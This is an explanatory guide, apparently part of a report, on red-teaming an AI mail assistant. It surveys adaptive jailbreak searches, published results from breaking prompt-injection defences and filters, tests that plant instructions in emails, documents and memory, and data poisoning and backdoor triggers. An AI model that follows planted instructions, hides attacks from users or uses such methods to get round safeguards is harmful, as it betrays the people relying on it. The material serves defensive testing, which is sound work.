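Images and audio give the attacker another way to deliver the same request. A filter that reads only text will miss words in a screenshot or a voice recording unless other software transcribes them first. The tester can take requests that the system refuses as text and submit them in each format the system accepts, after checking that the model understands a harmless request in that format. Otherwise, a model that can't read handwriting will appear safe only because it didn't understand the request.

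### Attacks that use the replies

An adaptive attack uses the system's response to one prompt to choose the next. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues describe a loop that all such attacks share, in which the attacker proposes a prompt, scores the result, selects the promising attempts and updates the search. They ran four versions of this loop against recent defences, using language models, gradients, reinforcement learning and people, so their settings give some idea of the resources each one needs.

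An attacking model is the easiest method to set up. In PAIR, the model revises one prompt at a time. Franco allowed 12 rounds in each of 8 parallel streams, or up to 96 prompts per request. Franco also ran Tree of Attacks, the branching search that Dheekonda and colleagues used. With three rounds, three variations per candidate and up to four candidates kept after each round, a single starting prompt leads to at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per scenario, in a search that kept a database of past attempts and used a critic model to score each one from 1 to 10.

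Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model the same number of queries either as independent tries or in a sequence where it could use earlier replies. It succeeded more often in sequence, by a margin that grew with the number of queries. But a failure to find a successful attack may reflect the attacking model's weakness. The model may refuse to write attacks (Franco used models with their refusals removed) or get stuck on one idea. Nasr and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same search, so several separate runs are better evidence than one long run.

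Random search doesn't need an attacking model. A program changes some characters, words or sentences, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Each step takes little compute, but the program may need a great many steps, and it needs a score that reflects partial progress. Some interfaces show how likely the model was to choose each token, which lets the program measure whether a forbidden reply is becoming more likely. If the only feedback is success or failure, the program has nothing to guide its changes until one succeeds, so a failed search is very weak evidence that no attack exists.

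Gradient search, the white-box method, uses the model's weights to calculate which token replacements look promising, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. This takes enough computing power to run the model many times. The method is also brittle, because the calculation treats tokens as if they could change smoothly and then has to round the result to real ones. If the search finds nothing, the optimiser may have failed even though the model is vulnerable. For a closed product, the tester can only search for strings on an open model and check whether they also work on the product.

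Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, rewarding successful attacks and adjusting the model's weights to make them more likely. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model five attempts per session and 32 sessions for each target, with access to the defended system's outputs. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defending models at once, using roughly as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model, and few testers can afford anything close to that.

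Such a test can mislead if it stops too early or if the attacker learns to exploit the scoring. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker got uniformly low scores early in training, then found a few partial successes and quickly turned them into a working attack. A tester who stopped early would have declared the defence sound. Against another defence, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed no real weakness. For much the same reason, Wallace and colleagues reject attacks in which the prompt already contains the forbidden material and the target model only has to translate it.

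Skilled people cost the most per prompt and can change their whole approach after one odd reply. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which participants could watch the target's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. When people find no successful attack, that result depends on who they were, how long they had and what they knew about the defences, so the tester should record all three.

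### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* appeared in October 2025, and the USENIX Security conference published it in 2026. Its 14 authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bypassed all 12 defences they tested. Their attacks had a success rate above 90% against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

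The table compares the team's best automated results with those of a fixed attack, a single template that comes with AgentDojo. Where there are two percentages, the target was Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a modified Llama model. A dash marks a defence that the team tested on other tasks.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive methods | Fixed attack | Automated adaptive attack |
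|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | Model-guided search, people | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Model-guided search, people | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | Gradient search, reinforcement learning | – | Bypassed |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful replies | Reinforcement learning | – | 100% |
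| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | – | Worked in every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Model-guided search, people | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | Model-guided search, people | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | Model-guided search, people | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Model-guided search, people | 0% | 71% |
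| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Model-guided search, people | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | – | Bypassed; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's tasks |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | Model-guided search, people | 0% | 89% |

Static tests missed these weaknesses because their attacks were not designed for the defence being tested. Developers often train a defence on known attacks and then test it on similar ones, so it can score well by recognising the style of those attacks. Attacks are also specific to their targets. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine models, the prompts that beat one model often failed on others. Attacks collected from last year's models can fail on newer models for the same reason.

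The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly how a fixed attack can mislead. With no added defence, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time and the adaptive search 75%. Someone who put a useless filter in front of this model and ran only the fixed attack could have reported that the filter blocked every attempt.

The study is less informative about ordinary attackers. Its rates measure the share of scenarios in which a determined attacker eventually succeeded, and they do not predict what share of real attacks will succeed. In the competition, at most 2.4% of submissions against MELON worked on any one model. Yet in the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, people between them broke all 29, while the search broke 69%.

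Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers advantages. The search against filters had access to the filter's confidence score, which a product would normally hide, and no security team suspended the account after fifty blocked attempts. They think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The results still matter despite those objections, because an amateur with a good attacking model could do much of the same in an afternoon. When the search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Keeping the defence secret didn't help much. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked and 95% with full knowledge.

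The study is also limited as evidence about the mail assistant's chat panel, because only two of its twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten dealt with prompt injection, mostly through instructions hidden in content. The study's case for adaptive testing therefore applies to user prompts better than its individual percentages do. The study excluded defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them.

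### Filters and the model behind them

A tester who sees only a final refusal can't tell whether the input filter, the model or the output filter caused it. Where access allows, the log should therefore record whether the input filter flagged the prompt, what the model would have replied, and whether the output filter stopped the reply.

Testing the filter and the model separately can make the filter look worse or better than it is. It looks worse when a disguise gets a request past the filter but also makes it unintelligible to the model. It looks better when prompts that worked on the bare model all fail at the filter because nobody revised them to get past it. The decisive test is an adaptive attack on the complete chain, in which the attacker gets the feedback a real user would get. A second run should also show the attacker the filter's score, to test the worst case.

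Filters and models can process the same text differently. Srivastava and colleagues cite work in which invisible characters and look-alike letters got past widely deployed filters, in some cases 100% of the time. The near-zero rates in Franco's encoding test don't contradict this, because Franco tested models through an interface without simulating a finished product's filters.

The tester should also send plenty of legitimate requests through the filter, because a filter that blocks everything would pass the attack test. PIGuard resisted attacks best among the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

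Automated attacks can also beat stronger filters. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report an automated attack that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter when the only feedback was whether each attempt was flagged. A company should therefore test how many blocked prompts one account can send before anybody notices.

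### Results on 2026 models

Franco's tree search succeeded on 8.52% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.02% against Fable 5 and 8.75% against Fable 5.1. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst, but Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain some of the difference.

Much of Fable 5's apparent strength came from returning empty replies. It gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.74% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.13% against Opus 4.8. Empty replies prevent harmful output, but a developer who later makes the model answer more often may lose that protection.

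OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted direct prompt injection better than GPT-5.1 on six benchmarks. GPT-Red generated the attacks in five of those benchmarks, and OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The result is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but an outside team's results would be more convincing for other attackers.

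The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long experts need to jailbreak a model, which is easier for a company choosing a model to interpret than a percentage from an unfamiliar test set. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. According to Computer Weekly, the time to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

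### A staged plan for the mail assistant

The company first writes down 40 goals for the attacks, each with a rule for judging success. About half involve harmful content relevant to a mail tool, such as a phishing message aimed at colleagues. The rest involve breaking company rules, such as by agreeing to a supplier's terms or revealing a canary in the system prompt. The company also gets the provider's permission, since a burst of jailbreak attempts may otherwise get the account suspended. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point for one small product, and a riskier product would need more.

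1. **Ordinary use.** Testers send 300 realistic requests without trying to cause trouble. Some should look alarming but be legitimate, such as a security officer asking for a summary of a phishing email. This stage ends with the list. If ordinary requests often fail, the company fixes that before paying anyone to attack the system.

2. **Fixed attacks.** A program sends ten wordings for each goal, including a few encodings and the languages staff use, and repeats each five times. That makes 2,000 prompts. The program always finishes the list, so that the company can compare versions later. A goal that fails when asked plainly goes to the developers and skips the next stages until they have fixed it.

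3. **An attacking model.** Each remaining goal gets up to 200 prompts, divided into four fresh starts of 50, with two of the starts run as conversations. Nasr and colleagues saw their search level off after 100 to 200 queries, so a much longer run would probably add little. Work on a goal stops once a person has confirmed a success and reproduced it. If a quarter of the goals fall, the whole stage stops, because the developers already have enough to fix. The maximum is 8,000 prompts, or about three hours at the speed Dheekonda and colleagues reported.

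4. **Skilled people.** Two testers spend three days on the most serious goals that survived. They get a description of the filters and the logs from stage three. They stop when the time is up, unless the last day turns up a new kind of failure, in which case the company pays for another two days.

Whoever confirms that an attack succeeded has to read the whole reply. Franco looked at a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker had asked for.

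The plan leaves out gradient search because the company doesn't have the model's weights. It also leaves out reinforcement learning because training an attacker would probably cost more than the assistant. The company can ask the provider whether it has used either method, and with what budget.

After a fix, the testers replay the prompts that succeeded, then run stage three again from new starting points, because other wordings may still work. The company can release the assistant when no attack achieves a serious goal within the full budget, and it should record that budget with the result. If the provider replaces the model, the testers restart at stage two, even if the new version is supposed to be safer.

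## Testing against instructions hidden in content the system reads

In every stage of that plan, someone types the attack into the panel. A stranger without an account can't do that, but can put instructions in an email, web page or shared document that the assistant reads when an employee asks for something ordinary. If the assistant follows those instructions as if the employee had typed them, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking.

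Jailbreak tests don't test for the right failure when instructions are hidden in content the system reads. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the latest contract to an outside address. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does little against this, because forwarding a contract is normal when an employee asks for it, and the instruction is wrong only because of who wrote it.

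Making a model more resistant to injections on one route can make it less resistant on another. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on tests and risks published with the model. Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the chat. Employees paste suppliers' emails into the panel all the time, so pasted text needs its own test.

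### Planting an instruction and watching what happens

The tester lists the sources of content in the company's drawing of the system, then adds sources that are easy to forget, such as web pages behind links, text inside images, error messages from other companies' mail servers and notes the assistant saves for itself. The list also includes tool descriptions, the short texts the model reads to learn what each tool does, because if the company installs another firm's plugin, that firm writes them.

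Testing one source and assuming the rest behave alike is risky. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with the same injection placed either in a tool's output or in its description. The attack on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time from the output and 74.6% from the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two tests, close to the half expected from unrelated rankings. For most models, though, testing only the tool output would not have missed a large weakness. For the median model, the higher of the two rates was only 1.4 percentage points above the rate for tool output.

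The tester then plants a harmless instruction in each source, such as a request to create a calendar event with a made-up string as its title. Every source gets a different string, so the tester can tell from the title which source's instruction the assistant followed. Failure First, a small test suite, uses a similar method to test agents that browse the web. Its 12 pages look like research articles and contain instructions to contact an address that the tester monitors.

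An injection's position also affects how well it works. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the most success against GPT-4o with injections near the end of a tool's response, so a tester who only places injections at the top of an email may underestimate the risk.

Two control runs make the result easier to interpret. In one, an employee openly asks for the calendar event, to confirm that the assistant can create it. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs each injected task alone, as if the user had asked for it. In the other, the assistant does its ordinary work with nothing planted.

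The tester uses an employee account to request something that makes the assistant read the planted text, such as a summary of the morning's mail. Asking whether an email looks suspicious would prompt the model to look for an attack. The tester then checks the reply, the calendar, the outgoing queue and the record of opened files. The reply alone is poor evidence because the assistant can write a good summary even after sending the contract.

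The scoring rule has to reflect this. IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios from a public attack competition, lists up to four criteria for each scenario, often including that the agent hides the attack from the user. Damianakis and Psounis count a scenario as broken only if the attack meets every criterion. Under that rule, an agent that sends the contract and then tells the user can count as secure, although the company would surely consider it a breach.

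If the simple instructions fail, the tester repeats the test with an attacking model that rewrites the email after each attempt. The tester has to decide what that model may see. A real stranger may see nothing, or perhaps an automatic reply, while most research gives the attacker the full transcript. It makes sense to test both levels of access and report the results separately. Between attempts, the tester should delete the earlier emails and any saved notes, or a later success may come from several attacks combined.

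As with filters, the tester also records how often the assistant completes the employee's task, with and without planted text, because an assistant that refused to open any email would otherwise pass the test.

### How AgentDojo scores usefulness and security separately

AgentDojo includes this measurement. It runs every user task with every injected task (an attacker's goal) in each of its four settings, which are the simulated office and three others. The 2024 version had 629 pairs.

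| Setting | User tasks | Injected tasks | Pairs | Example of an injected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

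Debenedetti and colleagues report three scores. The first is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. The second is the share of task-attack pairs in which it completes the user's task despite the attack and without harmful side effects. The third is the share of those pairs in which it achieves the attacker's goal. An agent that does nothing scores zero on all three, so readers who see all three scores won't mistake its inaction for security.

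Short programs score each run by inspecting the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account afterward. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a judge model because an injection that can take over the agent might also take over the judge.

The scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. With no attack present, the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks. Against GPT-4o, a fixed attack that addressed both the model and the user by name succeeded in 47.7% of pairs. A version that used the wrong name for the user succeeded roughly half as often as the generic version. More capable models were often easier to attack, since weaker ones tried to carry out the attacker's task and failed. A detector that scanned tool results cut the success rate to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent finished far fewer ordinary tasks.

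Damianakis and Psounis give current figures from a later version of AgentDojo with 949 pairs. The added pairs all come from the workspace setting, which now has 14 injected tasks instead of 6. AgentDojo's standard fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of pairs against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, and in 4.1% of a sample of 97 pairs against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The gap between the two models was much wider when the attackers adapted. Climbing the Hill, an attacking model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 84.1% of pairs against Qwen with up to 41 attempts at each. No attacker succeeded in more than 6 of the 97 pairs against Haiku, compared with 4 for the fixed attack.

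Haiku's result is impressive, but three of the four adaptive attackers used Qwen3.6-35B to write their injections, and a stronger model might have written more effective ones. Damianakis and Psounis did not test attacks on the most capable models, because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have cost too much.

They also count how many different injection techniques worked, which a success rate does not show. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes against Qwen relied on a claim of authority. Their own attacker, AutoPI, tries a list of 34 techniques and then reworks the attempts that fail. In this mode it broke only 42.9% of the pairs, about half as many as Climbing the Hill, but it succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 21 for Climbing the Hill. Developers use successful attacks to train the next model, so a narrow collection can leave gaps in its defenses. In one experiment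 they cite, a team added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training data, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The mail assistant's tester should therefore record the technique behind each success and try the missing ones before finishing.

### Defences against an attacker who rewrites the email

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) broke eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, before Nasr and colleagues broke their twelve. Three of the eight checked tool results for injections. Four changed what the model read, for example by repeating the user's request after the outside text. The last retrained the model on failed attacks. The team tested two agents, built on the small models Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool use.

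Without any defence or adaptation, the attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. The team then used gradient search to find strings that would get the attacker's instruction past each defence when added to it. With these strings, every defence on either agent let through more than half of the attacks. The defended Llama agent did far worse against the adapted attacks than the undefended one had against the originals. A trained classifier that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the adapted ones against Vicuna and 10% against Llama.

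These attackers had white-box access to both the agent and the defence, which a stranger sending an email wouldn't have. The models were weak even for 2025, and the team did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks. So the mail assistant's company can't use the study to estimate how often an attack on its product would succeed. But the study is a good reason to ignore a vendor's claim that a filter "blocks 61% of injections" unless somebody has attacked the filter itself.

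*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used newer models and gave the attacker only black-box access. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios. In each, an attacking model writes the attack text, sees the target's response and the score, and tries again for up to 15 rounds. The target has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and target. Each of the nine pairings ran five times per scenario, for a total of 945 runs.

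In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, the rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the test stopped. These figures come from the paper's July 2026 version. Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3% to 19.0% in the abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website.

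Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. The first-round success rate across all three targets is about 0.3%. At that rate, 15 independent tries would produce at least one success about 5% of the time, but the measured rate was 11.4%. A separate experiment on three scenarios supports this. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while one that couldn't see them succeeded in none.

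A stranger usually wouldn't get that much feedback from the victim, but could buy an account with the same product and practise there. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences, which worked again on the same model 67.2% of the time and on a different model 11.8% of the time. Keeping the name of the underlying model secret may therefore slow an attacker a little, though a determined one could practise on several models.

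The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. In one, an author's reply to reviewers contains a forged change to a review score. With 60 runs for each target, Gemini accepted the forgery 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. In another, the target must protect a password, and Opus failed in 30 runs, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the targets to trust the original task over later additions. In 45 runs for each scenario, accepted forgeries fell from 13 to 0 but password leaks stayed at 18, so a company that tested only one of these scenarios would misjudge the fix.

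Only 11 of the 21 scenarios involve indirect injection, and the targets had no real tools or document search, so the benchmark can't replace a test with a live inbox.

### Poisoned document stores and memory

A planted email usually matters on the day somebody asks about it, but a planted document can sit in a shared store for months until a question brings it up, and then affect everyone who asks something similar. If the search program returns the document for 30% of relevant questions and the model follows its instructions in 10% of those cases, the attack succeeds on 3% of relevant questions, and a tester who asks only one will almost certainly miss it.

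The tester should therefore measure retrieval separately from whether the model follows the hidden instructions, in the order that OWASP recommends for document tests. To measure retrieval, the tester collects perhaps 30 questions that staff ask about a subject, such as travel expenses, and counts how many return the planted document. An attacker would fill the document with words from likely questions, so the tester should too. In a second test, the tester supplies the document every time and counts how often the model follows the instructions. If the company later changes the search program, the tester needs to repeat only the first test.

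Some assistants save notes between sessions, such as that a supplier always wants invoices by Friday. An email could get the assistant to save a false note and recall it weeks later during an unrelated task. To test this, the tester uses an employee account to have the assistant read the email, then ends the session, deletes the email, and looks for the canary in the saved notes. Some days later, the tester uses the same account to give the assistant a different task that should make it recall the note. If the test ended with the first session, the tester would see only a normal summary and record a pass.

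An injection can also take effect later without any saved memory. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a defence in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, so a model asked only to read mail cannot send it. But if the conversation continues, an injection could include an instruction to wait for a task that needs the send function. The 2024 version of AgentDojo did not test this because each run contained a single user task.

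There is still little testing of such delays. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark for attacks over long interactions, criticises earlier work for concentrating on single-turn or static injections and neglecting those that build up gradually. A tester could imitate a gradual attack with five emails over a week, none of which looks suspicious alone. *AgentKillChain*, an unreviewed benchmark, includes delayed-memory scenarios, and its automatic scoring found no unsafe behaviour in them. The agent may have resisted the attack, never recalled the planted note, or done something that the scoring rules missed. Writing the false note directly into the agent's memory would help to distinguish these explanations. If the agent then acts on the note, the original attack failed at an earlier step.

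After the test, the tester should ask the security staff to find and remove every planted note, without telling them where the notes are. Deleting the original email doesn't remove what the assistant saved from it.

### Developers' figures for 2026 and the attackers they assume

Many of the published figures are based on the competition behind IPI Arena, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes scenarios that each have one place for the attacker's text and give the attacker and the agent a single turn each. Damianakis and Psounis write that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition in their own reports. These tests therefore simulate a skilled attacker who wrote several attacks in advance and doesn't revise them for the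 new model.

Recent models do well against that attacker. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, in which attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%. Gray Swan has since published results independently of the developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

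Other tests assume a more persistent attacker. Damianakis and Psounis report that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of Google's tool-use scenarios over 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique, text laid out to look like a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique but evidently didn't use it enough. Google's tests also differ in what the attacker can observe. The version of Tree of Attacks in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* receives only the target system's text, without the probability scores behind it.

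Anthropic assumes what it calls a permissive attacker in its adaptive tests of coding and computer use, where attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports from the Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026 that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards on. Anthropic reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios for the newer Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

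OpenAI's latest figures give the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. This means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, which seems close to Opus 5's 2.0%. But if that rate is for single attempts, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 35% of the time. OpenAI also doubts the usual tests. Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red partly because the company's newest models had saturated the common robustness evaluations.

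A vendor's results from August 2026 are far less comforting. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and each model failed in most of them. Their employer, Alice, works in AI safety and benefits from alarming results, just as developers benefit from reassuring ones. The choice of scenarios can probably explain much of the gap.

The mail assistant's company can reasonably use these figures to rule out a model with a rate of 94.3%, but not to choose between models with rates of 2.0% and 2.3%. To make that choice, it would have to connect both models to the same test inbox and send them the same emails.

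## Testing for poisoned training data and altered models

Sending two models the same emails won't reveal a fault that appears only in response to a phrase none of those emails contain. An attacker can create such a fault by data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data to change how the model behaves. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it is called its trigger. A backdoored mail assistant might write sensible drafts for months, then accept any price a supplier asks in a message containing a certain product code.

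### Four routes into the model

| Route | Example | Who can test it directly | What the mail assistant's company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Someone edits public web pages that the provider will collect | The provider | Ask which checks the provider ran |
| Fine-tuning or feedback data | A stranger sends emails meant for the next fine-tuning set; a hired rater rewards bad replies | Whoever collected the data | Check its own examples |
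| Third-party model | An attacker uploads an altered copy of a popular open model | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing, unless it switches to a downloaded model |
| Fine-tuning that removes safeguards | Someone trains the model on answers to requests it should refuse | The provider, and any customer who can fine-tune | Compare refusals before and after; test who can start a fine-tuning job |

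Most of the tests below are for developers and organisations that download models, since a customer of a hosted model can't see its training data or weights. The company's own fine-tuning examples are the easiest part for an outsider to reach. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list all involved systems that kept learning from new material, as the mail assistant would if it were regularly fine-tuned. In one case, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter.

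### Why prompting rarely finds a trigger

Suppose a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 1.25×10¹⁴, possible triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take nearly 4,000 years. Trying every two-token trigger would take 29 days, and trying every one-token trigger would take 50 seconds. Even these figures assume that the backdoor works every time and that the tester recognises the bad behaviour.

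A tester may also set off a backdoor by accident if the trigger is made of ordinary words, though a nonsense phrase would probably never come up. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent leak data through its tools. Two-word triggers went off in 0.2% to 0.3% of general queries not written to activate them, and five-word triggers in 0.1%. At a rate of 0.2%, a thousand ordinary prompts would activate the backdoor about twice. A tester who reads only the replies could easily miss both, so the tool calls need checking too.

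Some ways of prompting find backdoor triggers more often than chance. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two of them on six backdoored models. One repeats the same prompt, and the other feeds each reply back to the model as the next prompt. Feeding replies back found more triggers on four of the models, repetition found slightly more on a fifth, and neither found any on the sixth.

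To search systematically, the tester needs an assumption that rules out most possible triggers. One such assumption is that part of the trigger can also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* using random pieces of a five-token trigger. On a very small model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, which would shorten the 4,000-year search to about a minute. Other models needed three or more of the tokens or mostly did not respond to partial triggers, and the team found no clear pattern by model size.

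Another possible assumption is that the tester knows what the backdoor does and only has to find the input. Participants in a 2023 contest had this advantage because the organisers gave them the harmful outputs. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that finding some input that produced a given harmful output was much easier than recovering the trigger the organisers had planted.

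A substitute trigger may be good enough for a defender. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that most of the triggers its search found were garbled strings with little relation to the planted ones, but their success rate was on average less than five percentage points below that of the planted triggers. However, gradient search also finds garbled strings that jailbreak clean models. Before calling such a string a trigger, the tester should run the same search on a clean model and see whether it finds equally effective strings.

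A test for backdoors has to assume something about the attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without such an assumption, backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data. Suppose every email in the fine-tuning set that mentions Rotterdam has a reply promising delivery in two days. The examples would look the same whether an attacker planted them or the company has a warehouse in Rotterdam. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. An attacker who learns which assumption a test relies on can try to design a backdoor that violates it.

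### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to express the attacker's task as a percentage, which made poisoning seem harder as models grew, because even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an implausible amount of text for one person to plant. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

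The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of them, covering all four sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the bigger models were trained on much more text. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, were trained on half or double that amount. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which ordinary text was followed by a trigger and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To detect it, the team measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

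The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the training set contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set had 1,000 examples in total or 100,000.

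These were simple backdoors, and Anthropic describes the behaviours in the pre-training experiments as low-stakes. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent sending out files only in certain situations, may take more poisoned examples to implant. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a leading model of 2026.

It is also unclear whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. But this training targeted exactly the behaviour the backdoor produced, and a real developer wouldn't know what to target. Vassilev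 and colleagues cite other work in which backdoors survived safety training.

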